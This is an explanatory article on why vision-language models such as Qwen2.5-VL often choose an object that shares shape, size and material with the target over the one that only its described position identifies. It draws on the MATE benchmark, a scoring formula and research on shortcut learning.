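# Matching by shared attributes in vision-language models: why a look-alike object is chosen over the one a unique cue picks out

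## How a model picks one object out of several

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text together and answers in text. Much of its work depends on finding the one object in an image that the text refers to, and there may be several candidates. Sometimes the model picks an object with the same shape, size or material as the right one, even though the position given in the text fits only the right one. *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities* (Alonso, Azkune and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in one model, Qwen2.5-VL, but why it happens is still an open question.

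### From pixels to an answer

Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches, which are 16 by 16 pixels in the example in *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026). It turns each patch into a vector and then adjusts each vector using all the others, so that the vector for a patch of shiny grey also contains some information about the cube around it. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, join the words of the question in one sequence.

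Models differ in how they turn an image into input for the language model. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, divides an image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, which gives 576 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Some newer models have no separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B Unified, whose design *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts, projects patches straight into the language model. In all of these models, the language model receives a sequence of vectors, some from words and some from parts of the image.

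The model compares words with image patches through an operation called attention. It computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The more closely a word's query matches a patch's key, the more of that patch's content the model copies into the word's vector. The vector for "cube" can therefore receive content from the patches that show cubes. The model repeats this operation in each layer, and the vector at the last word of the prompt ends up containing the information the model needs to begin its answer.

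Most of what the model can use about an object is in the tokens for the image patches that cover it. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced those tokens with an average visual token and asked the model to draw a box around the object. The open model InternVL-3.5's score fell from 73 percent to 11 percent. When they replaced a random 16 percent of the tokens instead, the score was 70 percent.

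A model needs a separate signal for position, because two identical cubes look the same wherever they stand. Qwen3-VL adds position codes twice, once in the encoder and again in the language model. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that the encoder supplies most of the position information that models use. To find out when models use it, they showed a model three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of one by its place relative to another. They then replaced the model's internal state at the last word with the state from a run on a different picture. In Qwen2-VL-7B, doing this at layers 20 to 22 transferred only a position, and the model gave the colour of whichever square in the original picture stood at the other run's target position. From layer 23 on, the model gave the other run's colour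 instead. So the model finds the position before it retrieves the colour, and all five models in the study behaved this way.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, had already found the same two steps in Qwen2-VL-7B. When they swapped the position signals of two objects in the relevant layers, the model gave the other object's colour, with success rates of 93 to 99 percent. These models therefore encode position and use it. But every object in the swapping test had its own shape and colour, and Cui and colleagues traced the steps on questions the model answered correctly. Neither result shows what happens when two objects fit the words equally well and only position distinguishes them.

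### A scene with four objects

Suppose a model must identify which object in an image matches a text description of a small metal cube at the front left. The image contains four objects, all grey, and the text does not mention colour.

| Object | Shape | Size | Material | Position | Attribute overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cube | small | metal | front left | 3 |
| B | cube | small | metal | back right | 3 |
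| C | cube | small | rubber | front centre | 2 |
| D | sphere | large | rubber | close to A | 0 |

A is the target, the object the question is about, and every other object in the scene is a distractor. An attribute is a property such as shape, colour, size or material. The term excludes position, because the puzzle depends on the difference between position and the other properties. Attribute overlap is the number of attributes named in the text that an object shares with the target. Colour does not count here because the text does not mention it. B is a look-alike, meaning that it matches the target on every listed attribute and differs only in position.

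A distinguishing cue is information that is true of the target and of no other object in the scene. This is an old idea in language research. In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) set two conditions for computer-generated descriptions that people could follow. Everything in the description must be true of the intended object, and for every other object, at least one part must be false. "Small metal cube" meets the first condition but fails the second because it is also true of B, and adding the position would make it meet both.

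Dale and Reiter then added a third condition, that the hearer must know, or be able to see easily, that the first two hold. They borrow an example from earlier work by Appelt on the same problem, in which a passenger tells a stranger on the bus to get off one stop before she does. The description picks out exactly one stop but doesn't help him find it. A position given in the text could be just as unhelpful to a model that cannot match it to a place in the picture.

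D is in the scene for a related reason. Only A is at the exact position, but "front left" read loosely also covers D, so a model that used rough position and ignored the attributes would sometimes pick D, the large rubber sphere.

### Three ways to choose

**Overlap counting** means choosing the object with the most shared attributes and ignoring position. A and B tie at three and nothing breaks the tie, so over many such scenes the rule picks the target half the time and never picks C or D.

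Overlap counting always finds A when B is removed or made large, and fails only when B is a look-alike. It may therefore be what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the usual data but fails on data where only the intended rule works. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape appeared only in its own corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, the intended cue, and did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. With the cubes, shape would be the shortcut and position the intended cue.

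**Filtering** uses each part of the description to rule out objects, which is how Dale and Reiter treat the words of a description. "Cube" rules out D, "metal" rules out C, and the position rules out B, which leaves A. The order makes no difference as long as the model reads every cue correctly. But filtering does not restore an object once it has been ruled out. If the model misreads A's surface as rubber, "metal" removes the target and leaves B as the only small metal cube.

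**Weighing** adds up all the cues, so each one affects the choice. A and B still tie on attributes, but if the position signal is weak, A gets only a small bonus for being in the right place, and the model picks A somewhat more often than B. Position is also a matter of degree, so C gets partial credit for being nearer the described spot than B is.

There is some evidence that objects closer to the target are more likely to be chosen by mistake. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, showed seven models photographs of three to six things of one kind, such as a row of cars, and asked questions like what colour the leftmost one is. When they could trace a wrong answer to another object in the group, that object was next to the target about 80 percent of the time, in both the best and the weakest models. This figure overstates the effect, because most of the groups hold only three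 objects, and a model that picked among the wrong objects at random would choose a neighbour about 60 percent of the time. Some of the questions also mention a neighbour ("the car to the right of the red car"), which could raise the share further. The models still show a moderate lean towards nearby objects, where "nearby" means next in the row, whatever the distance in pixels.

### One formula for all three

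A single formula covers the three rules. It gives every object *o* a score:

score(o) = Σₖ wₖ × matchₖ(o) + wₚ × closeness(o)

The index *k* runs over the attributes in the text: shape, size and material. The term matchₖ(o) is 1 if the object has the described value of attribute *k* and 0 if it does not, and the weight wₖ sets how much such a match counts. Closeness(o) is 1 for an object at the described position and falls towards 0 with distance. The weight wₚ sets how much position counts. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities of being chosen:

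P(o) = exp(score(o)) / Σⱼ exp(score(j))

The sum in the denominator runs over all objects in the scene, so the probabilities add to 1. An object that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The formula describes which objects a model picks and how often, but the network may not compute these sums internally.

In an example with invented numbers, each attribute match is worth 2 points, and closeness is 1 for A, 0.9 for D, 0.6 for C and 0 for B.

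| Position weight wₚ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 35% | 6% | under 1% |
| 4 | 95% | 2% | 3% | under 1% |

The top row shows overlap counting. With wₚ = 0 the position term disappears, and because the attribute weights are equal, the score is the overlap times 2. C keeps its 6 percent only because a softmax gives every object a nonzero probability. Raising the attribute weights from 2 to 5 reduces C to about 0.3 percent, which for practical purposes matches the strict rule that chooses A or B with equal probability.

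The middle row shows weighing with a weak position signal. Filtering is the extreme case in which all the weights are large and each attribute weight exceeds wₚ, so no amount of closeness can make up for a wrong attribute.

In the bottom row, where position counts for a lot, the most common mistake changes from the look-alike B to C, the near miss in the front row. Which wrong object a model picks therefore provides information beyond its error rate.

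For the contest between A and B the formula becomes very short. They match on every attribute, so the attribute terms cancel:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(wₚ × (closeness(A) − closeness(B)))

C and D no longer appear in the ratio, so adding or removing such objects should leave it unchanged. The ratio depends only on the weight given to position multiplied by the gap in closeness. A model that represents the full gap of 1 and gives it a weight of 0.5 will favour A over B by 1.65 to 1. So will a model that gives position ten times that weight but represents the two places as nearly the same, with a gap of 0.1. Counting how often a model picks the look-alike therefore cannot show whether it gives position too little weight or represents the two places as too similar.

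The formula also assumes that each value stays with its own object, so that A's closeness never ends up in B's score. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, use the psychologists' term "binding" for keeping track of which features belong to which object. They argue that models often fail at it when several objects share features.

### Three explanations

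The shortcut explanation is that the model can read the position well enough but learned in training to rely on attributes, because they were nearly always sufficient, so wₚ is close to zero. The interference explanation is that binding fails because objects that share features have overlapping internal representations, so the model mixes up A's position with B's. This would fit the weaker position signals that Assouel and colleagues measured in pictures whose objects shared colours and shapes. The weak-position explanation is that the model uses the position but reads it too poorly, in the text or in the image, for the difference in closeness between A and B to decide the choice.

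## The finding: errors fall on objects that resemble the target

Alonso and colleagues found the preference for look-alikes using MATE, a benchmark of 5,500 questions they released in March 2025. They built it to test the broader skill of recognising that an object in a picture and an entry in a text are the same thing. They noticed the preference when they examined the errors of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and the most detailed evidence is a single breakdown of its answers in an appendix.

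### How a MATE question works

Each question comes with a computer-generated picture of three to ten simple solids and a text list of the same objects. The list gives every object's name, shape, colour, size, material, rotation and 3D coordinates, except that it always leaves out either colour or shape. The model can get the missing attribute only from the picture and the names only from the list.

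One scene in the paper has four objects, and its list leaves out colour:

| Name | Shape | Size | Material | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object_0 | cylinder | 0.7 | metal | 0.371, 0.445, 0.699 |
| Object_1 | sphere | 0.7 | rubber | 1.875, −1.769, 0.681 |
| Object_2 | cube | 0.351 | rubber | 3.605, −0.679, 0.349 |
| Object_3 | cube | 0.7 | metal | −0.904, −2.605, 0.699 |

Suppose the question is "What's the name of the red object?" The picture shows that the red object is a cylinder. The list has only one cylinder, Object_0, so that is the answer. Here red is the **pointer attribute**, the property that tells the model which object the question is about. The name is the **target attribute**, the property the question asks for. The cylinder shape is the **linking attribute**, which connects the object in the picture to its entry in the list. ("Target" on its own still means the object.)

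Half of the questions go in the other direction, from the list to the picture. To answer "What's the color of Object_2?", the model must first look up Object_2 in the list, where it is a small rubber cube. The picture contains only one small object, and it is green.

The pointer attribute is always unique, so the question is never ambiguous. The difficulty is in the link, which can require the model to combine attributes. Size alone is enough to find Object_2, but if all four objects were the same size, the model would need both material and shape, because Object_1 is also rubber and Object_3 is also a cube. Some scenes require three attributes.

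In other scenes, no combination of listed attributes identifies the target. If the scene above also contained a large blue metal cylinder, the red cylinder would have a look-alike. The list would contain two large metal cylinders with no colours, and only the coordinates would show which one was red. Every coordinates-only question contains at least one look-alike, because if each distractor differed from the target in some listed attribute, the attributes together would identify the target.

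The coordinates are positions in the 3D scene, so the model cannot read them off as pixel positions. The prompt explains the three axes. The first coordinate is depth, which increases towards the camera. The second runs from left to right, with zero in the middle. The third is the height of the object's centre, which adds little beyond size for objects standing on the ground. To tell two look-alikes apart, the model therefore has to estimate each one's depth and left-right position and compare them with the first two coordinates.

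### What people and models scored

Five people answered 384 of the questions from the same pictures and lists the models received. The table shows their scores beside those of the models, which date from 2023 to early 2025 and have all since had successors. The right-hand column covers a second set of 5,500 questions that can be answered from the picture alone or the list alone, according to the dataset's page from HiTZ, the Basque research centre that hosts MATE.

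| | Linking picture and list | Picture or list alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 83.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 74.7% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 67.2% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 55.2% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.5% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 24.4% | 83.0% |
| Molmo | 19.5% | 70.8% |
| Random choice | 22.0% | 22.0% |

The better models answered nearly every question about the picture or the list alone, but scored 15 to 31 points lower when they had to connect the two. Alonso and colleagues divide the task into steps they saw people follow: find the object by its pointer attribute, work out which other attributes set it apart, use those to find it in the other source, and read off the answer. Since the models could search either source, they locate the problem in the second step, choosing the linking attributes.

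The control questions are too easy to establish that. Each one has a unique pointer, such as "What is the color of the cone?" in a scene with one cone. Linking often requires searching for a combination of attributes, such as the only metal cylinder among metal cubes and rubber cylinders. The picture-only questions also ask only about colour and shape, so they don't test whether the model can read size, material or position from the picture, although all three can serve as links. Qwen2.5-VL scored 99.7 percent on these questions, but it could still be poor at reading where objects are.

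Models also did worse in scenes with more objects. With ten objects, people still scored 95.8 percent, while Claude 3.5 fell to about 66 percent and GPT-4o to about 57. Scores on the picture-only and list-only questions stayed fairly steady. Alonso and colleagues attribute the decline to interference, but larger scenes also contain more look-alikes. If each object's attributes were chosen at random from four shapes, two sizes and two materials (16 combinations), a target would have at least one look-alike in 12 percent of three-object scenes and 44 percent of ten-object scenes. A model that suffered no interference but could not use position would therefore also do worse as objects were added.

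### Wrong answers usually belong to another object

The stronger models rarely miscopied or invented a value when they answered wrongly. Only 7 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers and 3.6 percent of Claude 3.5's matched no object in the scene. The rest were real values from the scene, which suggests that the models chose the wrong object and then reported its name or colour accurately. By contrast, more than 80 percent of Llama 3.2's wrong answers matched nothing in the scene, so its low score is weak evidence of how it chooses between objects.

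This measure overstates the evidence for some questions. There are only eight colours, and a scene with ten objects can contain most of them, so even a random guess would often match the colour of some object. Names, rotations and coordinates are better evidence because each value normally belongs to one object.

A model that chooses the wrong object can also give the right answer by luck. When the question asks for a size, the wrong object often has the same size as the target, and picking any object at random gives the correct size 48 percent of the time. This helps to explain why Qwen2.5-VL scored higher on sizes (86.7 percent) than on names (81.5 percent). It cannot explain why the model scored only 64.8 percent on coordinates, since names and coordinates are both unique to an object.

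### Accuracy falls as the link needs more attributes

Alonso and colleagues then sorted Qwen2.5-VL's results by what the model needed to make the link. The ranges below cover different attributes and combinations of them.

| What identifies the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attribute | 77–92% |
| Two attributes together | 52–71% |
| Three attributes together | 44–57% |
| Only the 3D coordinates | 48.7% |

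The coordinates-only score in the last row lies inside the range for three attributes in the row above, so it is not clear evidence of a failure to use position. In a three-attribute scene, the target is the only object that matches on every attribute. A model could therefore ignore position and still get every question right, but Qwen2.5-VL got about half of them wrong.

Overlap counting cannot fully explain how this model chooses, because the rule would give perfect scores in the first three rows, where the model makes errors. Those errors must come from a problem in matching attributes or in getting from the matched object to the answer. The same problem may well affect the coordinates-only scenes too.

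The exact percentages are uncertain. The same analysis of the older Qwen2-VL used only scenes with seven objects, because those divide equally among the four cases. If the Qwen2.5-VL analysis did the same, each row covers about 170 questions, and the margin of error on 48.7 percent is roughly 7 or 8 points.

### Which objects the model chose

The appendix groups Qwen2.5-VL's answers to the coordinates-only questions by how many attributes the chosen object shared with the target. The model chose the target in 52.0 percent of cases, a look-alike in 30.8 percent, and an object that differed from the target in at least one attribute in 14.8 percent. The remaining 2.4 percent of answers could not be tied to an object. The model's accuracy here is slightly higher than the 48.7 percent in the main analysis, possibly because the two figures cover different sets of scenes.

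Look-alike errors are the most common kind, but that could simply reflect which objects were available. For a rough comparison, the last column of this table shows where wrong choices would fall if the model picked among the distractors at random. It covers seven-object scenes with at least one look-alike, again assuming four shapes, two sizes and two materials.

| Wrongly chosen object | Share of all answers | Share of wrong choices | Expected at random |
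|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike, no mismatch | 30.8% | 68% | 19% |
| One mismatch | 9.3% | 20% | 27% |
| Two mismatches | 4.4% | 10% | 38% |
| Three mismatches | 1.1% | 2% | 16% |

When Qwen2.5-VL picks the wrong object in these scenes, it picks a look-alike more than three times as often as random choice would, and it almost never picks an object that has nothing in common with the target. The random rates would change somewhat if they were calculated from the real mix of scenes, but no plausible mix would close a gap this large. Shared attributes therefore strongly influence which wrong object the model picks, which is the preference Alonso and colleagues report.

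The true share of look-alike errors may be higher than 30.8 percent. MATE uses four sizes, 0.35, 0.351, 0.7 and 0.701, and nobody could see the difference between the first two or between the last two. If the breakdown treats 0.35 and 0.351 as different sizes, some of the objects it counts as having one mismatch are in fact look-alikes.

### A true description can only produce a tie

The design of MATE rules out the simplest account of how shared attributes could outweigh position, in which the model counts matching attributes and picks the object with the most. The list describes the target accurately, so the target matches its description on every attribute. A look-alike can match as many attributes as the target but never more, so counting could produce a tie but never a preference for the look-alike. Attributes could outweigh position in such a count only if the description were wrong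 about the target, which requires scenes with deliberately false descriptions.

A model that guessed between the target and the look-alikes that fully match it would pick the target half the time with one such look-alike in the scene and a third of the time with two. Qwen2.5-VL picked the target in 52.0 percent of answers and a fully matching look-alike in 30.8 percent, so it was correct in 63 percent of the answers where it chose one or the other.

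Even if the breakdown covers only 170 questions, coin-flip guessing would do this well only about once in a thousand tries. This suggests that the model makes some use of position, but not enough to choose reliably.

The model chose the target 1.7 times as often as the look-alike. If each scene had one look-alike, the weight on position multiplied by the gap in closeness in the scoring formula would be about 0.5.

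The 63 percent average could mean that position helps the model slightly in every scene. It could also mean that the model uses the coordinates perfectly in about a quarter of the scenes, perhaps those where the two look-alikes are far apart, and guesses in the rest. A plot of errors against the distance between the look-alikes would distinguish these cases.

A model could also beat 50 percent without using position. For its main results, MATE includes two solved examples in each prompt, both about the same picture as the question. In one prompt printed in the paper, the scene has three objects and the examples give the colours of both distractors, so a model could work out the target's colour by elimination.

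In larger scenes elimination helps less, but it still matters. Take seven objects with one look-alike, and suppose the examples cover two of the six distractors at random. They include the look-alike a third of the time. A model that counted overlap, crossed out objects it had already seen in the examples, and guessed when a tie remained would be right 67 percent of the time:

⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔

This is slightly above what Qwen2.5-VL achieved. The model's average score on all MATE questions was 77.8 percent without examples and 80.1 percent with them, which is some evidence that elimination does not explain all of the lean towards the target. But if coordinates-only questions make up about a quarter of the benchmark and the whole gain fell on them, their score would have risen by roughly nine points, enough to explain most of the lean. The whole gain probably didn't fall on those questions,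 since examples also show the model what kind of answer to give. Still, the 63 percent is weaker evidence for the use of position than it looks. Scoring the coordinates-only questions without solved examples would be an easy way to settle this.

### A sensible method makes the same mistakes

A model could filter correctly by attributes, leaving two large metal cylinders in the list, and then choose between them by comparing their coordinates with a poor estimate of where the red cylinder is. It would choose the target somewhat more often than the look-alike, and nearly all of its errors would fall on the look-alike.

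A person with a blurred sense of depth would produce the same pattern of errors. Ruling objects out by their attributes is the correct first step, and when it works, only look-alikes are left to confuse with the target. So the concentration of errors on look-alikes is not by itself evidence of a bad rule.

The 14.8 percent of answers with a mismatch are hard to explain by either method alone, since neither overlap counting nor error-free filtering would select a rubber cylinder when a metal one was available. Occasional misreading would account for them. If the model mistakes the target's shiny surface for a matte one, it will look for a rubber cylinder, which has one mismatch. Two misreadings in the same scene should be rarer than one, and three rarer still, which matches the order in the table. Objects close to the target could also attract errors, but the breakdown does not include distance.

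Alonso and colleagues themselves doubt that the model adds up matches. They write that Qwen2-VL does not seem to "simply aggregate all available attributes", because its accuracy falls as the link needs more attributes. A model that compared all attributes at once would find the target just as easily whether the link needed one attribute or three, while a model that searched for a distinguishing combination, as people do, would have more difficulty when the combination was longer.

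This argument works against a model that adds up matches without error. It is less convincing against one that adds them up imprecisely, because scenes that require three attributes also contain more near misses. If no two attributes are enough to identify the target, then for each pair there must be a distractor that matches on both and differs in the third, which makes at least three near misses. For a large metal cylinder, the scene must contain a small metal cylinder, a large rubber cylinder, and a large metal object of another shape. Scenes in which one attribute is enough may contain no near misses.

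If each attribute match adds 1.3 points, a value chosen here to fit the results, the scoring formula predicts that the model would choose the target 79 percent of the time with one near miss, 65 percent with two and 55 percent with three. This calculation ignores position and all objects other than the target and the near misses. The percentages fall within the ranges that Alonso and colleagues measured for one, two and three linking attributes. The agreement proves little, because the number of near misses in their simpler scenes varies, but it shows that a fall in accuracy does not rule out imprecise adding.

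Near misses may also explain why Qwen2.5-VL chose an object that matched on all attributes in 83 percent of the coordinates-only questions but in only 44 to 57 percent of the three-attribute questions. The coordinates-only scenes contain at least two such objects, so the model has more chances to choose one, and those scenes don't have to contain three near misses.

### Numbers in place of words

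The position cue in MATE is unusual because it is a coordinate, such as 0.445. People ordinarily say "the leftmost cube" or "the one at the back", which only requires the model to put the objects in order. With a coordinate, the model must also estimate how far to the right of centre 0.445 is in that particular picture, allowing for perspective, which makes distant objects look closer together. A model could fail at this and still have no trouble with "leftmost".

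Coordinates are a hard cue, but people can use them. They made errors on only 2.1 percent of the questions that link picture and list. Even if only a quarter of those questions depended on coordinates and every human error fell there, people would still have answered more than nine in ten of the coordinate questions correctly. It is usually enough to see which of two cylinders is further left and which entry has the smaller second number, so they did not need exact values. Qwen2.5-VL had the same information. The experiment does not show whether it failed to order the objects in the picture, failed to interpret the numbers, or did both correctly but gave the result too little weight.

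Generated pictures have a similar drawback. They gave Alonso and colleagues exact control over which attributes the objects shared, but the researchers acknowledge that such pictures leave out much of what happens in natural images. Two objects in a photograph usually differ in lighting, wear or background as well as position, and a model could use any of these extra differences to tell them apart.

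The breakdown of choices also covers only one model, the version of Qwen2.5-VL with about seven billion parameters. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had similar overall scores on MATE, and their wrong answers also came mostly from other objects in the scene. But a model that confused the target with its neighbours instead of its look-alikes could get the same score, so these results don't show which kind of object those two models confused with the target.

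## First explanation: a shortcut learned in training

When only position separated the target from a look-alike, Qwen2.5-VL chose the target just 1.7 times as often as the look-alike. According to the shortcut explanation, the model can read position, but training so rarely required it that the weight on position, wₚ, stayed close to zero.

### Why ordinary tests miss a shortcut

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues set out the general idea of a shortcut by sorting the rules a neural network could learn according to where they fail. Some rules fail on the training examples. Others fit those examples but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is called overfitting. A shortcut works on both the training examples and new ones of the same kind, and fails only on data of a different kind.

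A network could tell the stars and moons in their pictures apart by shape or location, but also by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. More pictures of the same kind would never show which rule the network had learned. Varying the sizes at random would make pixel counting fail, just as moving the shapes made the location rule fail.

In their view, a good test of this sort uses data that clearly differ from the training data, has a well-defined right answer, and is too hard for most current models. MATE's coordinates-only questions have a well-defined answer, and Qwen2.5-VL got about half of them wrong. It is harder to say how far the questions differ from the model's training data, because its developer, Alibaba, has not released that data.

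### How the weight on position could stay low

Training usually works by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy, which here is −log P(target). Geirhos and colleagues point out that this penalty encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works. The scoring formula shows why. Each training example changes wₚ in proportion to

closeness(target) − Σⱼ P(j) × closeness(j)

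This expression is the target's closeness minus the average closeness of the objects the model would choose. Suppose a scene has two objects, the target has closeness 1 and the other has closeness 0, and the weight on position, wₚ, starts at zero. If the other object is a look-alike, the model picks each half the time and the expression equals 0.5. If the other object differs in one attribute, and the weight on that attribute has already reached 5, the model picks the target 99.3 percent of the time and the expression equals 0.0067. The look-alike scene therefore raises the weight on position about 75 times as strongly.

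If one training scene in a thousand contained a look-alike and the rest were like the easy scene, wₚ would at first grow about 70 times more slowly than if every scene contained a look-alike. It would still grow, because none of these examples lowers it. The shortcut would last only if training ended before wₚ grew large enough to matter, or if other examples, such as descriptions that give the wrong position, lowered it again.

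### How often training data require position

Both conditions are plausible for image captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched several training sets for spatial phrases such as "left of" and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1 percent of captions in LAION-2B, a huge web collection, describe a visible spatial relation, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent. Spatial relations were more common in the training data of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 (4.7 percent) and Molmo (2.2 percent).

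People leave position out of captions because readers seldom need it. Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog". Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Spatial language appeared in 8 percent of captions when the instruction was general and in 21 percent when it asked for the positions of objects. Some of the spatial language in existing data is also wrong. Much of LLaVA-1.5's training text came from GPT-4, which sometimes wrote "left of" for something on the right.

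Besides captions, the evidence includes datasets that deal directly with picking out one object. The best known are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which researchers use for both training and testing. In these datasets, people describe an object in a photograph so that someone else can find it. *Comprehension-guided referring expressions* (2017) reports that the people who wrote the 141,564 descriptions in RefCOCO+ could not use location words. A model can therefore learn that whole dataset from appearance alone.

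RefCOCO, by contrast, gives a model plenty of practice with position, but only in short phrases that place an object within the picture. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes a system trained to write descriptions like those in RefCOCO, which produced phrases such as "bottom left donut" and "right sandwich". Training on RefCOCO gives no practice in matching a picture to a list of 3D coordinates. Given this training data, a model is unlikely to neglect position in general, but it could plausibly neglect unusual position cues like MATE's.

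### Finding the object without the full description

A model can sometimes find the right object without using the position given in the description. *Visual Referring Expression Recognition* (Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2018) tested this on RefCOCOg (called Google-Ref in the paper) by training systems on incomplete input and measuring how often they still found the right object. The systems are long out of date, but the dataset is still in use.

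| What the system could use | Right on first choice | Target in top two |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and full description | 70.5% | 92.6% |
| Picture and the type of object described | 48.8% | 84.2% |
| Picture only | 41.1% | 73.1% |
| Random choice | 20.4% | 40.3% |

A system that never saw the description found the target twice as often as chance, largely because of how the dataset was built. Its makers chose only targets that had other objects of the same type in the picture, so a system could ignore anything that appeared once. Also, 43 of the 90 object types were the target less than 1 percent of the times they appeared. The description still mattered, since the full system, which saw it, was right 29 percentage points more often on its first choice.

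Cirik and colleagues also removed every word except nouns and adjectives, which deletes phrases such as "next to" and "behind". Accuracy fell by only 1.8 points in one system and 4.0 in another, so relations between objects mattered little, although both systems had been designed to handle them. The systems may still have used simple position, because some position words remained, such as the adjective "left" in "the left cup".

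In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) used human judges to check RefCOCOg and found that 83.7 percent of its test descriptions identify the object regardless of word order. They also asked people to alter descriptions so that the target changed, and the systems of the time did much worse on the altered versions.

### Do modern models still take the easy route?

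Recent vision-language models score around 90 percent on the three RefCOCO datasets. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ref-Adv* that these scores are a poor measure of reasoning. Descriptions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ average 3.6 words, and the longer ones in RefCOCOg often contain more details than are needed to identify the target. They also say that the pictures contain few distractors, by which they mean other objects of the target's type. Their counts support this best for RefCOCOg, which averages 1.64 distractors. RefCOCO averages 3.99, almost the same as the 4.01 in their new benchmark, though a few crowded pictures could be raising RefCOCO's average.

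The new benchmark, Ref-Adv, shares its name with an earlier dataset by Akula and colleagues. It has 5,000 descriptions of objects in real photographs. Each picture contains at least two distractors, including a "hard distractor" that fits part of the description. GPT-4o drafted most of the descriptions, with instructions to include only the details needed to identify the target. Three people then checked each description, and the researchers kept only those that all three judged correct and unambiguous.

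They compared the benchmarks by removing information from the descriptions. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger version of the model in the MATE breakdown. An answer counts as correct if the box the model draws overlaps enough with the true one.

| Description given to the model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
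| One detail removed | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| Words in random order | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| Only "the one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |

Removing a detail lowered the model's score by about 5 points on the older datasets, so the model barely needed the missing detail there. The drop on Ref-Adv was only slightly larger, at 6.4 points. Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts, but the table supports a weaker claim. If every detail in Ref-Adv were necessary, removing one would leave the target tied with at least one other object, and the score should fall by roughly half, to about 29 percent, rather than to the 51.9 percent reported.

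Such a small loss could mean either that the detail was unnecessary in that picture or that the model was not using it. Deleting the position from a description would not affect a model that ignored position. The test cannot show whether the model ignored position, because it removes details at random without separating position from attributes.

Newer models score higher on Ref-Adv, but still well below their scores on the older datasets. On a public subset of 1,142 questions, the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 39.3 percent and the largest Qwen3.5 model 68.0 percent. Models that write out their reasoning tend to score higher. The reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 59.5 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for the ordinary version. In the examples Dong and colleagues examined, models often chose the hard distractor. This resembles the preference found with MATE.

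The lower scores on Ref-Adv don't prove that models use shortcuts on the older datasets. Ref-Adv also includes smaller objects, and 21 percent of its descriptions use negation, compared with 1 to 3 percent in the RefCOCO family, so even a model that uses no shortcuts could score lower on it.

### Similar shortcuts in other tasks

Researchers have found stronger evidence of shortcuts in tasks where they could control the data more closely. The models neglected a different cue in each task.

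| Task | What the models relied on | What they neglected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | Shared words | Word order and grammar | Sentences with the same words but different meanings |
| Completing a picture puzzle | The commonest features among the answer options | The puzzle itself | Options with no commonest features |
| Reaching for an object with a robot arm | The object's place in training | Where the object is now | Moving the object |

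The best-documented case is the sentence task, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models only checked whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. A model using that rule would correctly accept "The actor paid the judge" after "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly accept it after "The actor was paid by the judge".

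The training data did little to discourage models from using the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it among the 392,702 in MNLI, a standard training set for this task. About half of the contradicting examples had a "not" or similar word in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

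They then built a test set called HANS, in which the rule gives the right answer half the time. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly always correct when the rule was correct, but when it was wrong they mostly scored below 10 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Untrained people found the test fairly hard, but they did about equally well on both halves (75 and 77 percent), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' pattern.

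This problem has persisted since 2019. In *UNMASK* (2026), the old language model BERT, trained on MNLI in the usual way, scored 84.6 percent on ordinary test questions but only 9.5 percent on HANS questions where word overlap gives the wrong answer. A training method designed to counteract shortcuts raised the HANS figure to 54.3 percent, with large differences between runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) used a new training method to improve the HANS scores of newer models from the LLaMA and Qwen families, mainly on the questions where the shortcuts fail.

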